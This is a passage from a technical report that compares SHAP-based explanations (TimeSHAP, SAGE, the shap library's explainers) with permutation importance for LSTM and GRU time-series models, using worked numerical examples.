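where C(m, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With seven players, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/7 and a coalition of three only 1/70. The empty and the full coalition have infinite weight, so the formula must match them exactly. In the game with temperature and wind, the two amounts must therefore add up to 8 while staying as close as possible to 4 and 1, the effects of each feature alone. Splitting the gap of 3 equally gives 5.5 and 2.5 again. With all coalitions included, the regression always reproduces the Shapley values, and with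 a sample it approximates them. Villani and colleagues warn that for long windows the weights can become too small for the computer to represent.

Both estimators satisfy the sum rule by construction, no matter how few orders or coalitions they sample, so a correct sum is not evidence that the sample is large enough. You can check the sample size by rerunning the estimator with a different random seed.

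Gradient-based methods are faster because they work backwards through the network instead of trying coalitions. DeepLIFT compares every internal quantity with its value for a background input and passes the differences back to the inputs, using a different rule for each kind of operation. The deep explainer in the shap library averages the results over many background samples and, according to its PyPI project page, uses the Shapley formula for products.

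An LSTM needs a rule for dividing a product between its factors because its gates multiply its stored state. Suppose a forget gate is 0.9 and the stored state is 10, compared with 0.5 and 4 for the background window. The product is 9 instead of 2, a difference of 7. Treating the gate and the state as players in a two-player game multiplies each one's change by the other's average value. The gate gets 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and the state gets 6 × 0.7 = 4.2, which add up to 7. Multiplying each change by the ordinary gradient at the current window instead gives 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, which add up to 9.4.

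The library's gradient explainer uses ordinary gradients instead of special rules. It averages the gradients at random points between the background and the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. For the product above, this also gives 2.8 and 4.2 once it has averaged enough points. In general, the values add up to approximately the right total, but their division among the inputs may not exactly match the Shapley division.

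### TimeSHAP

Bento and colleagues developed TimeSHAP because an explainer that perturbs only the newest event misses what the hidden state carries.

Freezing the hidden state can give a misleading ranking of the features. In window A of the small network, the prediction of 10 is the sum of 5 from the stored state, 2 from the last x1 reading and 3 from the last x2 reading. With a background of zeros and a frozen hidden state, x2 therefore ranks above x1, even though x1 contributes 6 over the whole window and x2 only 4. Treating the hidden state as another player would attribute 5 to the past, but would not show which feature or event it came from.

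TimeSHAP instead changes the input sequence and runs the network on it from the start. It arranges the sequence as a grid with features as rows and events as columns, and applies KernelSHAP in three ways, two of which explain features and events. To explain features, it replaces entire rows with the training means. To explain events, it does the same with entire columns. For a given prediction, the SHAP values of the features have the same sum as those of the events, because both calculations use the same original grid and the same fully replaced grid.

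Explaining every cell separately would usually take too much computation, so TimeSHAP first finds the important rows and columns. It treats each cell where an important row and column cross as a separate player and groups the remaining cells. In one illustration with 10 features and 60 events, this reduces 600 cells to 13 players.

Long histories are a problem even when only events are players. TimeSHAP therefore prunes the distant past:

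1. Cut the sequence just before the latest event, and treat the older and newer parts as two players.
2. Compute the exact Shapley value of the older part, which takes only four coalitions.
3. If its size is at or above a threshold η, move the cut one event further back and try again.
4. At the first cut where it is below η, keep all the older events together as one player and explain the newer ones separately.

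The number of trials grows only linearly with sequence length. One weakness is that the threshold applies to the combined value of the older events, which can be close to zero when large contributions of opposite sign cancel.

Bento and colleagues explained an account-takeover model, a GRU that a fraud-detection company trained on about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings. They explained only sequences that the model had flagged. Pruning with η = 0.025 shortened the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. With a budget of 32,000 coalitions, this raised the share of sequences for which they could compute exact values from 10% to 58%, and reduced the relative spread between repeated runs from 1.71 to 0.98. That spread is still large, so a single run on a long sequence is not very reliable.

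On average, the latest event contributed 0.28 to the score, and each of the four events before it contributed between 0.03 and 0.13. The model gave one sequence of 286 events a score of 0.84. The latest transaction contributed only 0.001 of that, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a transaction followed that change, a pattern that fraud analysts know from stolen accounts.

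The SHAP values for each feature also helped to find faults. Two features had a SHAP value of zero in every sequence, and the raw data showed that both were constant. The customer's age ranked third, with an average contribution of 0.09, and a separate audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often. The SHAP values showed that the model used age, but they could not reveal the unequal error rates because they don't compare predictions with outcomes, as the audit did.

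### Segments, groups and models that accept missing inputs

WindowSHAP treats contiguous stretches of time as the players and fills absent stretches with replacement values or samples. (Its "windows" are segments of what this report calls a window.) Grouping time steps reduces the number of players, but a fixed boundary can split an event.

Kim and Park's GroupSegment-SHAP first groups features that have strong statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence that a correlation would miss. Within each group, it then cuts the window wherever the distribution of the readings shifts. One player might be two moving averages of a share index over the last seven days.

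Kim and Park tested GroupSegment-SHAP on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window in both directions, with data on human movement, electrical transformers, heartbeats and the S&P 500. They replaced the highest-ranked cells with means and measured how fast the model's loss rose. GroupSegment-SHAP had the highest score on all four datasets. On the electrical transformer data it scored 26.5, compared with 24.4 for the best alternative and 14.9 for TimeSHAP. Most of the benefit on those data came from grouping the features. In a separate test, removing the grouping lowered the score from 25.9 to 18.2, while replacing the data-driven segments with fixed ones lowered it only to 23.3.

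Kim and Park's method also recovered planted patterns best in simulations, though they acknowledge that they built those patterns as groups and segments, which may favour it. The method has drawbacks for a global ranking. It gives all the features in a group one shared value, so it cannot rank them against each other. It also divides each window separately, so a player in one window may have no counterpart in the next.

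SHAPformer, which Hertel and colleagues published in December 2025, needs no background data. It is a transformer trained with random parts of its input masked, so it can forecast from any subset of the inputs. To compute v(S), it blocks attention to the missing inputs and makes one prediction. With 13 players, it can evaluate all 8,192 coalitions, and it explained a forecast of German electricity load in 0.6 seconds. Its forecast error was about 1% higher than an ordinary transformer's, and it took much longer to train.

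SHAPformer ranked the past load first, while sampling-based SHAP on the ordinary transformer put more weight on the hour and the day of the week. Those are two different models, so the rankings can differ even if both explanations are right. For the same reason, SHAPformer cannot explain an already trained LSTM. Hertel and colleagues suggest that other networks could learn to handle missing inputs if their training randomly dropped features.

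### What the shap library does with LSTM and GRU layers

Methods that need only a model's predictions work with any recurrent layer. The TimeSHAP package accepts PyTorch and TensorFlow models, including LSTMs, according to the copy of its readme on ecosyste.ms. The shap library's deep explainer does not work with every recurrent layer.

An early version of shap supported the TensorFlow components that LSTMs used at the time, according to old release notes archived by Safety. TensorFlow 2 changed how programs run, and that support broke. In a forum post titled *AttributeError*, a user reports that the deep explainer crashed on a simple Keras LSTM with shap 0.44.1 and TensorFlow 2.10.

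GitHub's *WIP* ("work in progress") discussion records a shap developer's attempt at a repair. The new code produced values for LSTM and GRU layers in simple stacks, but whether those values summed to the correct total depended heavily on the input. Another user got zero for every value. The developer found that TensorFlow was hiding operations the explainer must access, and in the comments archived in June 2024 could not say when this would be solved. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), which run to version 0.52.0 of May 2026, list no later fix for LSTM or GRU layers.

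In PyTorch, the difficulty is that the explainer overrides gradients only for the operations on its list and uses ordinary gradients for the rest. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* explains that such software usually keeps a dictionary of the nonlinear operations whose gradients it must override, and that most implementations hide this from the user. The shap developers have added layer types one at a time, including the SELU activation in 2024 and the Identity and Flatten layers in 2025, but the release notes never mention LSTM or GRU layers. Before the explainer supported Flatten, it printed a warning about an "unrecognized" module, as a user reported in *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*. Ordinary gradients are harmless in a layer that only reshapes its input, but in an LSTM they produce errors like the 9.4 in place of 7 above.

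The sum rule exposes such errors because a gradient-based calculation doesn't automatically satisfy it. For the forget gate, the total was off by 2.4. Values of zero everywhere also fail, unless the prediction equals the background average. A failed check is a reason to change the estimator. The deep explainer runs this check by default, but it has done so for PyTorch models only since version 0.43.0 (October 2023), so older PyTorch results may contain unnoticed errors. A developer on GitHub who switched the check off to get past an error warned that the values might then be inaccurate.

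The gradient explainer accepts models from both frameworks, but its SHAP documentation does not guarantee support for recurrent layers. On a GPU, PyTorch may raise an error that a recurrent layer's gradients are available only in training mode. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Been getting this error RuntimeError*, this happens because Nvidia's cuDNN library does not store the intermediate results during evaluation. Switching the model to training mode would remove the error but also turn on dropout, which would make the predictions random. A contributor in a thread reposted by Lightrun recommends disabling cuDNN for the calculation, which avoids the error without turning on dropout.

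With either explainer, the analyst should add up the SHAP values of all cells in each of a few dozen varied windows and compare each total with the prediction minus the average background prediction. The gradient explainer's totals will be slightly off because it samples at random, but the gap should shrink with more samples. Matching totals do not prove that the values are divided correctly among the features. To check the division, the analyst can compute exact SHAP values for a handful of windows, with whole features as players, and compare them with the explainer's results. With only seven features, these exact values may be all the analyst needs.

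### From single predictions to a ranking

The usual global score is the mean absolute SHAP value:

importance of feature j = average over windows of |φ(j)|

In the table for the four windows, x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 1. For a linear network whose rescaled weighted histories follow a normal distribution, the score is about 0.80 times the size of the rescaled weight. The varying feature's weight of 1.15 therefore gives the score of 0.91 found above, and the steady feature's weight of 1.75 gives 1.40.

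The gradient-based explainers return a value for every cell, so the program must sum each feature's signed values over the time steps before taking absolute values. For a model with several outputs, the deep explainer returned a list with one entry per output before version 0.45.0. It now returns a single array with the outputs on the last axis, so old code that picks the first entry gets the first window instead of the first output.

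Averaging SHAP values by time step makes sense only if a step means the same thing in every window, such as "one hour before the forecast". The tenth word of a film review, for example, differs from one review to the next. The shap library's LSTM example omits the usual summary plot for this reason and suggests grouping the values by word.

The ranking also depends on which windows enter the average. *Dual-Tracer Imaging and Deep Learning for Real-Time Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis* uses only patients whom the model had not seen in training, to avoid overly optimistic results. The bank's ranking describes flagged sequences, so a feature that mainly lowers the scores of honest customers could rank low there but high among all customers.

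Absolute values are necessary because the signed values of x1 in the table (3, −1, 1 and −3) average to zero, but they discard the direction of each effect. A feature that always raises the prediction by 1 gets the same score as one that raises it by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 otherwise. A feature that moves the prediction by 20 in one window out of twenty and has no effect in the rest also gets that score. If the rare windows are floods or frauds, users may care about that feature most.

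The ranking also hides opposing effects within a single prediction. The model from the first section that subtracts one copy of a feature from the other always predicts zero, but both copies get large SHAP values of opposite sign and rank as important.

Plotting the signed values against the feature's readings recovers much of this information. Hertel and colleagues' bar chart for the German load shows holidays and temperature with similar, modest importance. Their scatter plots show that holidays lower the forecast, though less at night, and that temperature raises it mainly on cold days.

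## Why the two methods can rank the same features differently

Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP always give the same ranking for one kind of model. The derivation shows which conditions have to fail before the rankings can differ.

### A case where the rankings must agree

The small linear network predicts w1·S1 + w2·S2, where S1 and S2 are the weighted histories of its two features. Suppose the target equals this prediction plus noise unrelated to the inputs. Suppose also that the weighted histories follow a normal distribution, the loss is squared error, and both methods use marginal removal, which replaces a feature's history with one from an unrelated window.

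Take one feature with weight w and weighted history S, and let V be the variance of S. Shuffling replaces S with S′ from another window. The other feature's term appears in both the target and the prediction, so it cancels, and the error becomes

noise + w(S − S′)

S and S′ are independent and each has variance V, so their difference has variance 2V. The average squared error is the noise variance plus 2w²V. Before shuffling it was the noise variance alone, which gives

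permutation score = 2w²V

The feature's SHAP value in a window is w(S − mean S). A normal variable's mean absolute distance from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so

mean absolute SHAP = |w| √(2V/π)

Squaring this and multiplying by π gives 2w²V again:

permutation score = π × (mean absolute SHAP)²

A larger SHAP score therefore always means a larger permutation score, and the rankings match. The bars in the two charts still differ in proportion. The steady feature from earlier scores 2.3 times as high as the varying one by permutation (6.1 against 2.6), but only 1.5 times as high by SHAP (1.40 against 0.91). Taking the square root of the permutation scores removes this difference. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) defines permutation importance with the square root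 included and derives the same formula for linear regression.

The derivation does not assume that the two features are independent. If two roof sensors have weights of 1 and 0.5 and readings of variance 1, their permutation scores are 2 and 0.5 and their SHAP scores are 0.80 and 0.40, whether their correlation is 0 or 0.99. Correlation alone cannot make the rankings conflict when both methods use marginal removal. It can contribute to a conflict only in combination with something else, such as a nonlinear model that gives strange outputs for combinations of readings absent from its training data.

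Correlation between features affects which model training produces. Earlier researchers found inflated permutation scores for correlated features in random forests. Bladen and colleagues attribute the inflation to the way trees are grown. A tree splits on one feature at a time, and features with a shared effect are strong candidates for the early splits. This is a property of the forest itself, so anyone using any method to describe the forest has to account for it. Methods that retrain the model, such as LOCO, are also sensitive to correlation. In Bladen and colleagues' linear setting, the square root of the LOCO score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − Δ, where Δ sets how strongly the features are mixed together.

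### Features that multiply each other

Now let the model contain a product:

f = x1·x2 + 0.6·x3

Each x is one feature's weighted history. The three are independent standard normal variables, and the model still fits perfectly.

Shuffling x1 changes the prediction by x2(x1 − x1′). The average square of this change is the average of x2², which is 1, times the average of (x1 − x1′)², which is 2. Therefore, x1 and x2 each have a permutation score of 2. The linear formula still holds for x3 and gives a score of 2 × 0.36 = 0.72.

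SHAP averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which the features can join. If x1 joins before x2, the background values of x2 average zero, so the product averages zero and x1 contributes nothing. If x1 joins after x2, it contributes all of x1·x2. Its SHAP value is therefore x1·x2/2, and so is that of x2. The mean absolute value of x1·x2 is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so x1 and x2 each score 0.32, while x3 scores 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48.

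Permutation importance ranks x1 and x2 far above x3, while SHAP ranks x3 first. They differ because shuffling either x1 or x2 disrupts their whole product, so permutation importance assigns the full increase in loss to each, whereas SHAP splits the product's contribution between them. The permutation scores add up to 4.72, but shuffling all three features together raises the loss by only 2.72, because the separate scores count the product twice.

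The gap widens with longer products. In x1·x2·x3, each factor still has a permutation score of 2, but SHAP gives each factor only a third of the product, and its mean absolute SHAP value falls to 0.17.

An LSTM is full of products because its gates multiply its stored state. Suppose that s is a temperature history held in the cell state, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that wind controls the forget gate g. In calm windows the gate is 0.9 and in gusty ones it is 0.1, and half the windows are of each kind. Pressure p, also with mean 0 and variance 1, enters separately with a weight of 0.3:

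f = g·s + 0.3·p

The gate is always 0.4 away from its mean of 0.5, so its variance is 0.16, and shuffling wind gives a permutation score of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. Pressure scores 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. When SHAP adds wind before temperature, wind contributes nothing because there is no stored history for the gate to scale. When SHAP adds wind second, it contributes (g − 0.5)·s, which has a mean absolute value of 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. SHAP averages over the two orders, so wind scores 0.16, while pressure scores 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24. Temperature ranks first by both methods, with 0.82 by permutation and 0.40 by SHAP, but permutation ranks wind above pressure and SHAP ranks it below.

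So a feature that works mainly through the gates will tend to rank lower by SHAP than by permutation. How much lower depends on what the gate multiplies. If the stored temperatures averaged well above zero, wind would change the prediction even on its own, and its SHAP values would include that change as well. In a real network with dozens of state entries and several gates per entry, it is hard to work out from the weights how much lower the feature will rank.

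### Rare events

The permutation score of a linear feature depends on its variance, while mean absolute SHAP depends on its average distance from the mean. For normally distributed histories, a larger variance means a larger average distance, but this need not hold for a feature that usually varies little and occasionally takes extreme values.

Suppose a feature has weight 1, and its weighted history is 5 in 1% of windows and 0 in the rest. Releases from a dam might look like this to a river model. Its variance is 25 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.2475, and its permutation score is twice that, or 0.495. Its mean is 0.05, so its SHAP value is 4.95 in the rare windows and −0.05 in the others. The mean absolute value is

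0.01 × 4.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.099

By comparison, a normally distributed feature with variance 1 and a weight of 0.2 has a permutation score of 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16. Permutation importance ranks the dam first, with a score six times as large, while SHAP ranks it second. Half of the dam's SHAP score comes from windows in which no water was released.

The dam ranks lower under SHAP because the ranking averages absolute values, not because of how SHAP values are calculated. If the analyst averages the squared SHAP values instead, the dam scores 0.2475 and the ordinary feature 0.04, exactly half their permutation scores. Mean squared SHAP values are half the permutation scores in any perfectly fitted additive model, whatever the features' distributions, but not in models that multiply features. In the x1·x2 example, the mean squared SHAP values are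 0.25 for x1, 0.25 for x2 and 0.36 for x3. The feature x3 still ranks first because x1 and x2 are each credited with half of their product, which has only a quarter of the product's variance.

If the target has no noise, permutation importance computed with absolute error ranks the two features in the same order as SHAP, with scores of 0.099 for the dam and 0.23 for the ordinary feature. But with normally distributed noise of variance 1, the scores become 0.083 and 0.031, and the dam ranks first again. When the noise is large, a small change in the prediction lowers the absolute error almost as often as it raises it, so small effects add almost nothing to the score.

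Scores for rare events are also unreliable in small test sets. Out of 1,000 windows, about ten would contain a release of water, and if the windows overlap, all ten may contain the same release. The permutation score then reflects how the model handled that one event.

### The profile over time

Squares and absolute values also give different pictures of how far back a network looks. Take the varying feature from earlier and treat each step separately:

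| | Newest step | Middle step | Oldest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Permutation score | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Share of total | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share of total | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Both methods rank the steps in the same order, but SHAP scores fall more slowly as the steps get older. In a network with a longer memory, this difference is large enough to change conclusions. If a is 0.9 and the window is long, the most recent 11 steps account for 90% of the total permutation score, but reaching 90% of the total SHAP score takes 22. For this kind of steady decay, permutation importance always makes the memory look about half as long, because it squares the lag weights, which makes them fall twice as fast.

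The order can also reverse when an analyst adds up the scores of individual steps into periods. In the same network, the last five steps make up 65% of the permutation total but 41% of the SHAP total. The permutation chart would suggest that the model relies mostly on the last five readings, and the SHAP chart that it relies mostly on earlier ones. Both calculations are correct. Taking the square root of each permutation score before adding them up gives the SHAP shares.

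### Two design choices and four measures

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the effects of many possible removals. In all the examples above, both methods remove features in the same way, so two choices are left:

| | Measure the prediction | Measure the loss |
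|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature, keep the rest | Mean squared change in prediction under shuffling | Permutation importance |
| Average over all coalitions | Mean absolute SHAP | Loss-based Shapley importance (SAGE) |

Permutation importance and SHAP differ in both choices. Each of the other two measures shares one choice with permutation importance and the other with SHAP.

The mean squared change in prediction is the easier of the two to compute. It uses the same shuffles as permutation importance but compares the new prediction f′ with the old prediction f instead of the target:

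prediction-change importance = average of (f − f′)²

It needs no targets. Its relation to the permutation score follows from expanding the squares for one window with target y:

(y − f′)² − (y − f)² = (f − f′)² + 2(y − f)(f − f′)

The left side averages to the permutation score. On the right, the first term averages to the prediction-change importance, and the second depends on the model's errors, y − f. If the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the second term averages to zero and the two measures are equal. That is why every permutation score in the three examples above is also a prediction-change score.

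For the four windows worked by hand earlier, the prediction-change scores are 13.3 for x1 and 3.3 for x2, while the permutation scores are 12 and 4. The scores differ because the model's errors in those windows are slightly related to the features, which lowers the permutation score by 1.3 for x1 and raises it by 0.7 for x2. When the model fits worse, this effect can be large enough to change the ranking of the features or make a permutation score negative.

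Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the choice between prediction and loss matters. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that the two versions coincide for an optimal model with squared error and conditional removal, and they call the distinction "artificial". They want to understand the process that generated the data, and they treat the model as a stand-in for it. For someone who wants to understand one trained network, the distinction is real, because the network's errors are part of what they need to explain.

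### Loss-based Shapley importance

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, fill the last box of the table with a method called SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. The players are the features, and the payoff of a coalition S is the amount by which it reduces the loss:

v(S) = average of L(y, mean prediction) − average of L(y, f_S)

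Here f_S is the model's prediction averaged over background histories for the features outside S, while the features in S keep their true histories. When S is empty, f_S is the mean prediction and the payoff is zero. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game, given by the same formula as for SHAP.

The values sum to the loss from always predicting the mean minus the loss of the full model. They are signed and in units of loss, so taking absolute values is unnecessary. The formal definition uses conditional removal, but the published algorithm and the examples below draw the missing features marginally. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that the two versions estimate different quantities and can rank features differently.

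Like the sampling estimator for SHAP, the algorithm restores features in random orders. For each order, it draws a new window and its target, then credits each feature with the drop in loss when that feature is restored. It therefore does not have to explain each prediction first.

The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest values. Computing SHAP values of the loss for every example and averaging them gives the same values, but in their tests this took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

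SAGE averages the model's predictions over a feature's replacement values before it computes a loss, while permutation importance computes a loss for each replacement value and then averages the losses. In a perfectly fitted linear model with independent features, the SAGE value is w²V, where w is the feature's weight and V is its variance. This is half the permutation score, because averaging the predictions first removes the variation that individual replacement values add.

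With all four measures defined, the examples can go side by side. Each entry gives the scores of the two features whose order is in question, and the prediction-change scores equal the permutation scores throughout:

| Example | Permutation and prediction change | Mean absolute SHAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: x1 against x3 | 2 and 0.72 | 0.32 and 0.48 | 0.50 and 0.36 |
| Gate: wind against pressure | 0.32 and 0.18 | 0.16 and 0.24 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
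| Rare event: dam against ordinary feature | 0.495 and 0.08 | 0.099 and 0.16 | 0.248 and 0.04 |

For the dam, SAGE ranks the features as permutation does because it also uses squared errors. For the gate, it ranks them as SHAP does, though by a narrow margin, because it also splits the credit for a product. In the x1·x2 example, SAGE falls between the two. It gives x1 half of the product's variance, whereas SHAP splits the product itself, which leaves x1 with only a quarter of the variance. As a result, x3 overtakes x1 when its weight passes 1 under permutation, 0.71 under SAGE and 0.40 under SHAP. At the weight of 0.6 used above, the order reverses only if a method both splits the credit and stops using squared errors.

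SAGE can disagree with both permutation importance and SHAP even when those two agree, so it is not simply a compromise between them. Squaring a sum creates products of its terms, so features interact in the squared loss even when they only add up in the prediction, and correlations between them affect their SAGE values. For a perfectly fitted linear model with marginal removal, a feature's SAGE value is the covariance between its term and the whole prediction. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 each have a variance of 1, x1 and x2 have weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and x3 is independent of both with a weight of 1.2. Permutation importance (2, 2 and 2.88) and SHAP (0.80, 0.80 and 0.96) both rank x3 first, but SAGE (1.9, 1.9 and 1.44) ranks it last.

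The covariance can even be negative. If the model is x1 − 0.5·x2 and the correlation is again 0.9, the SAGE values are 0.55 and −0.20, even though the model fits perfectly. Restoring x2 alone makes the predictions worse because it adds only the negative term, −0.5·x2. Covert and colleagues show that an optimal model cannot have negative values under the original definition, which uses conditional removal, so the negative value here comes from the marginal draws.

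In other cases the dependence on correlation is helpful. The model from the first section subtracts one copy of a noise feature from the other, and permutation importance and SHAP both rank the two copies as important. The copies' SAGE values are zero, which fairly reflects that the model does no better than a constant.

In practice, SAGE and permutation importance may often give similar results. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features from five datasets, none of them time series, and checked how well the sum of each subset's importance scores correlated with the retrained model's performance. The correlations for SAGE and permutation importance differed by at most 0.003, and permutation importance had a slightly higher correlation on one dataset. SAGE did better when they ranked the pixels of handwritten digits and retrained a classifier on only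 the top ones.

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on how often the choice of payoff matters for sequence models. The study computed Shapley values for an LSTM, a transformer and a linear forecaster on three datasets, including the Jena weather data. Replacing the loss with the prediction as the payoff changed the top feature in only one of the nine model-dataset pairs, the linear forecaster of exchange rates. But the top feature is less likely to change than the lower ranks, where features are closer together, and on two of the three datasets the target's own history dominated in all three models. The study's global scores also average absolute values over single cells, so they differ from SAGE values.

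Zhao and colleagues show that, for a linear forecaster with squared error and fixed replacement values, inputs interact in the loss only in pairs. Averaging each input's contribution over one order of adding the inputs and the reverse order therefore gives exact loss-based Shapley values too.

### Which disagreements are errors

Some disagreements come from mismatched settings. The comparison is faulty if one ranking adds up single cells and the other treats each history as a unit, or if one covers all customers and the other only the flagged ones, even if each ranking is fine by itself. It is also faulty if the SHAP estimate fails the sum rule, or if two features' scores differ by less than the variation between repeated runs.

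For classifiers, analysts often compute SHAP values on the log-odds, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, while the loss used for permutation importance depends on the probability itself. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of fraud from −1 to 1 and another raises them from 4 to 6. Each contributes 2 on the log-odds scale, but the first raises the probability from 27% to 73% and the second from 98.2% to 99.8%. If the transaction is fraudulent, log loss falls by 1.0 in the first case and by less than 0.02 in the second. A feature that mostly adds certainty to obvious cases can therefore rank high by SHAP and low by permutation importance, unless the analyst computes SHAP values on probabilities.

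The disagreements about products, rare events and time profiles remain when every setting matches and every calculation is exact. Both results are correct, because the methods measure different things. If a wind sensor might fail and start sending readings from some other day, the permutation score shows how much the average loss would rise. Here the whole product should count toward the score of both its factors, because the failure of either sensor would ruin it. SHAP is the better choice if a forecaster has to explain to users how much of today's forecast is due to the wind and how much to the temperature, because those shares have to add up to the forecast. SAGE values have the same advantage for dividing up the model's accuracy.

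The dam example shows that the choice of method may also depend on how much different errors matter. Squared error gives a few large misses more weight than many small ones, so a permutation ranking based on it does too. Users of flood warnings probably want this. For a forecast of average monthly flow, a ranking by mean absolute SHAP may better describe the model's ordinary behaviour.

A ranking that is correct for one purpose can lead to a wrong decision when used for another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against treating any global Shapley score as a criterion for selecting features, and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. In the x1·x2 model, for example, an analyst who must give up one sensor and follows the SHAP ranking would drop x1 or x2, since both score below x3. The loss would then rise by 1, even after retraining, because either factor is useless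 without the other. Dropping x3 instead would raise the loss by 0.36.

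## What a negative permutation score means

A negative permutation score means the model predicted the test windows better with the feature scrambled than intact. This result applies to one trained network and one set of windows, so the feature may still carry information about the target, and a network retrained without it may do no better.

As the previous section showed, the score under squared error is the average squared change in the prediction plus a term that depends on the model's errors. The first term is never negative, so the score can be negative only if the errors are related to the feature strongly enough for the second term to outweigh the first.

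Fisher and colleagues, who mostly report the ratio of the two losses, discuss ratios below 1. Their example is a model that treats a feature and the target as positively correlated when the correlation is negative. Such a model can still predict well if its other features are good, but they argue that it is usually suboptimal. If we gradually change its weights into those of the best model of the same kind, which does benefit from the feature, the ratio must equal 1 at some point, where scrambling the feature does not affect the loss. If the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, the model at that point predicts at least as well as the flawed one.

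The loss of an LSTM is not convex in its weights, but a similar conclusion follows from averaging its predictions. Suppose we run the network on each window with many donor histories and average the predictions. The squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. The averaged predictor therefore has at most the scrambled loss, which is below the ordinary loss when the score is negative, and it ignores the feature's true history. So if the score stays negative beyond the test windows, there is always a better predictor that doesn't use the feature.

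### A formula for the sign

In the small linear network, the prediction is w·S plus the other feature's term, where S is the permuted feature's weighted history and w is its weight. If r is the target minus the other feature's term, the ordinary error is r − w·S and the scrambled error is r − w·S′, where S′ comes from another window. Subtracting the mean squared ordinary error from the mean squared scrambled error leaves 2w times the covariance of r and S.

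Let V be the variance of S, and let b be that covariance divided by V. Then b is the weight that the evaluation data would give the feature if the rest of the model stayed fixed, and

permutation score = 2·w·b·V

Fisher and colleagues prove an equivalent formula and note that it extends to any model that sums separate functions of its features. In the four-window example, x1 has w = 2 and b = 1.8, and x2 has w = 1 and b = 1.2. Both histories have a variance of 5/3, so the formula gives 12 and 4, the same values as in the tables.

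If the model is correct, b equals w and the formula reduces to 2w²V, as in the previous section. *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure* (Föge, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) derives the same quantity, twice the variance of the feature's contribution, for random forests. The score is negative exactly when w and b have opposite signs.

A linear model fitted by least squares has b = w for every feature on its training windows, so none of its scores there can be negative. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, makes b somewhat larger than w but leaves the sign the same. A negative score for such a model must therefore come from a difference between the training and test windows, or from training that stopped before reaching the minimum.

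The formula also shows that a harmful feature can have a positive score. Scrambling removes the feature's information from the prediction and adds random variation. Holding the feature at its mean only removes the information, and changes the loss by 2wbV − w²V. With w = 0.1, b = 0.04 and V = 1, the permutation score is +0.008, but holding the feature at its mean would lower the loss by 0.002.

### Does redundancy cause negative scores?

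Analysts sometimes explain a negative score by saying that the feature is redundant. To test this, let the target be S1 plus noise, and let S2 be a near-copy of S1 that adds nothing of its own. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The value of b for the copy is then 0.9 × (1 − w1), where w1 is the weight of S1:

| Weight of S1 | Weight of S2 | b for S2 | Score of S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
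| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | +0.018 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.009 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.09 | +0.018 |

The features are equally redundant in all three rows, but only the second row has a negative score, because there the model counts the same signal twice. In the first row, the model gives S1 slightly too little weight and the copy makes up the difference. In the second, S1 already has too much weight and the copy adds more of the same signal. In the third, S1 also has too much weight, but the copy corrects for it by subtracting.

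Redundancy pushes b towards zero because, when the model uses S1 well, the copy has little left to explain. The sign of b then depends on other factors, such as overfitting, a change in the data or noise in the test set.

Ordinary training discourages double counting because it raises the loss. The weights in the second row raise the loss 0.022 above its minimum, compared with only 0.002 for those in the first. When least squares overfits two features with a correlation of 0.9, the errors in their weights have a correlation of about −0.9, so if one weight is too high, the other is usually too low. The copy's true score is negative only when both errors have the same sign, which happens in about one fit in seven. In this setting, redundancy therefore makes negative scores rarer than they are for a useless feature that is independent of the others, whose true score is zero and whose measured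 score is negative about half the time.

Reports on other models don't suggest that redundancy pushes scores below zero either. The scikit-learn guide warns that correlated features can score lower because the model still has access to a permuted feature's information through another feature. In random forests, correlation tends to inflate the scores, and *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) shows that this can produce spurious signals.

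A feature with no relation to the target can still get a positive score if it is correlated with a useful feature. Suppose one sensor records air temperature plus an error caused by sunlight, and a second records only that error. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first predicts the air temperature perfectly. The second sensor has w = −1 and b = −1, so its score is positive. Features like this are called suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives a positive permutation score for a suppressor in a linear model whenever it is correlated with the useful feature.

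### When the relation has changed

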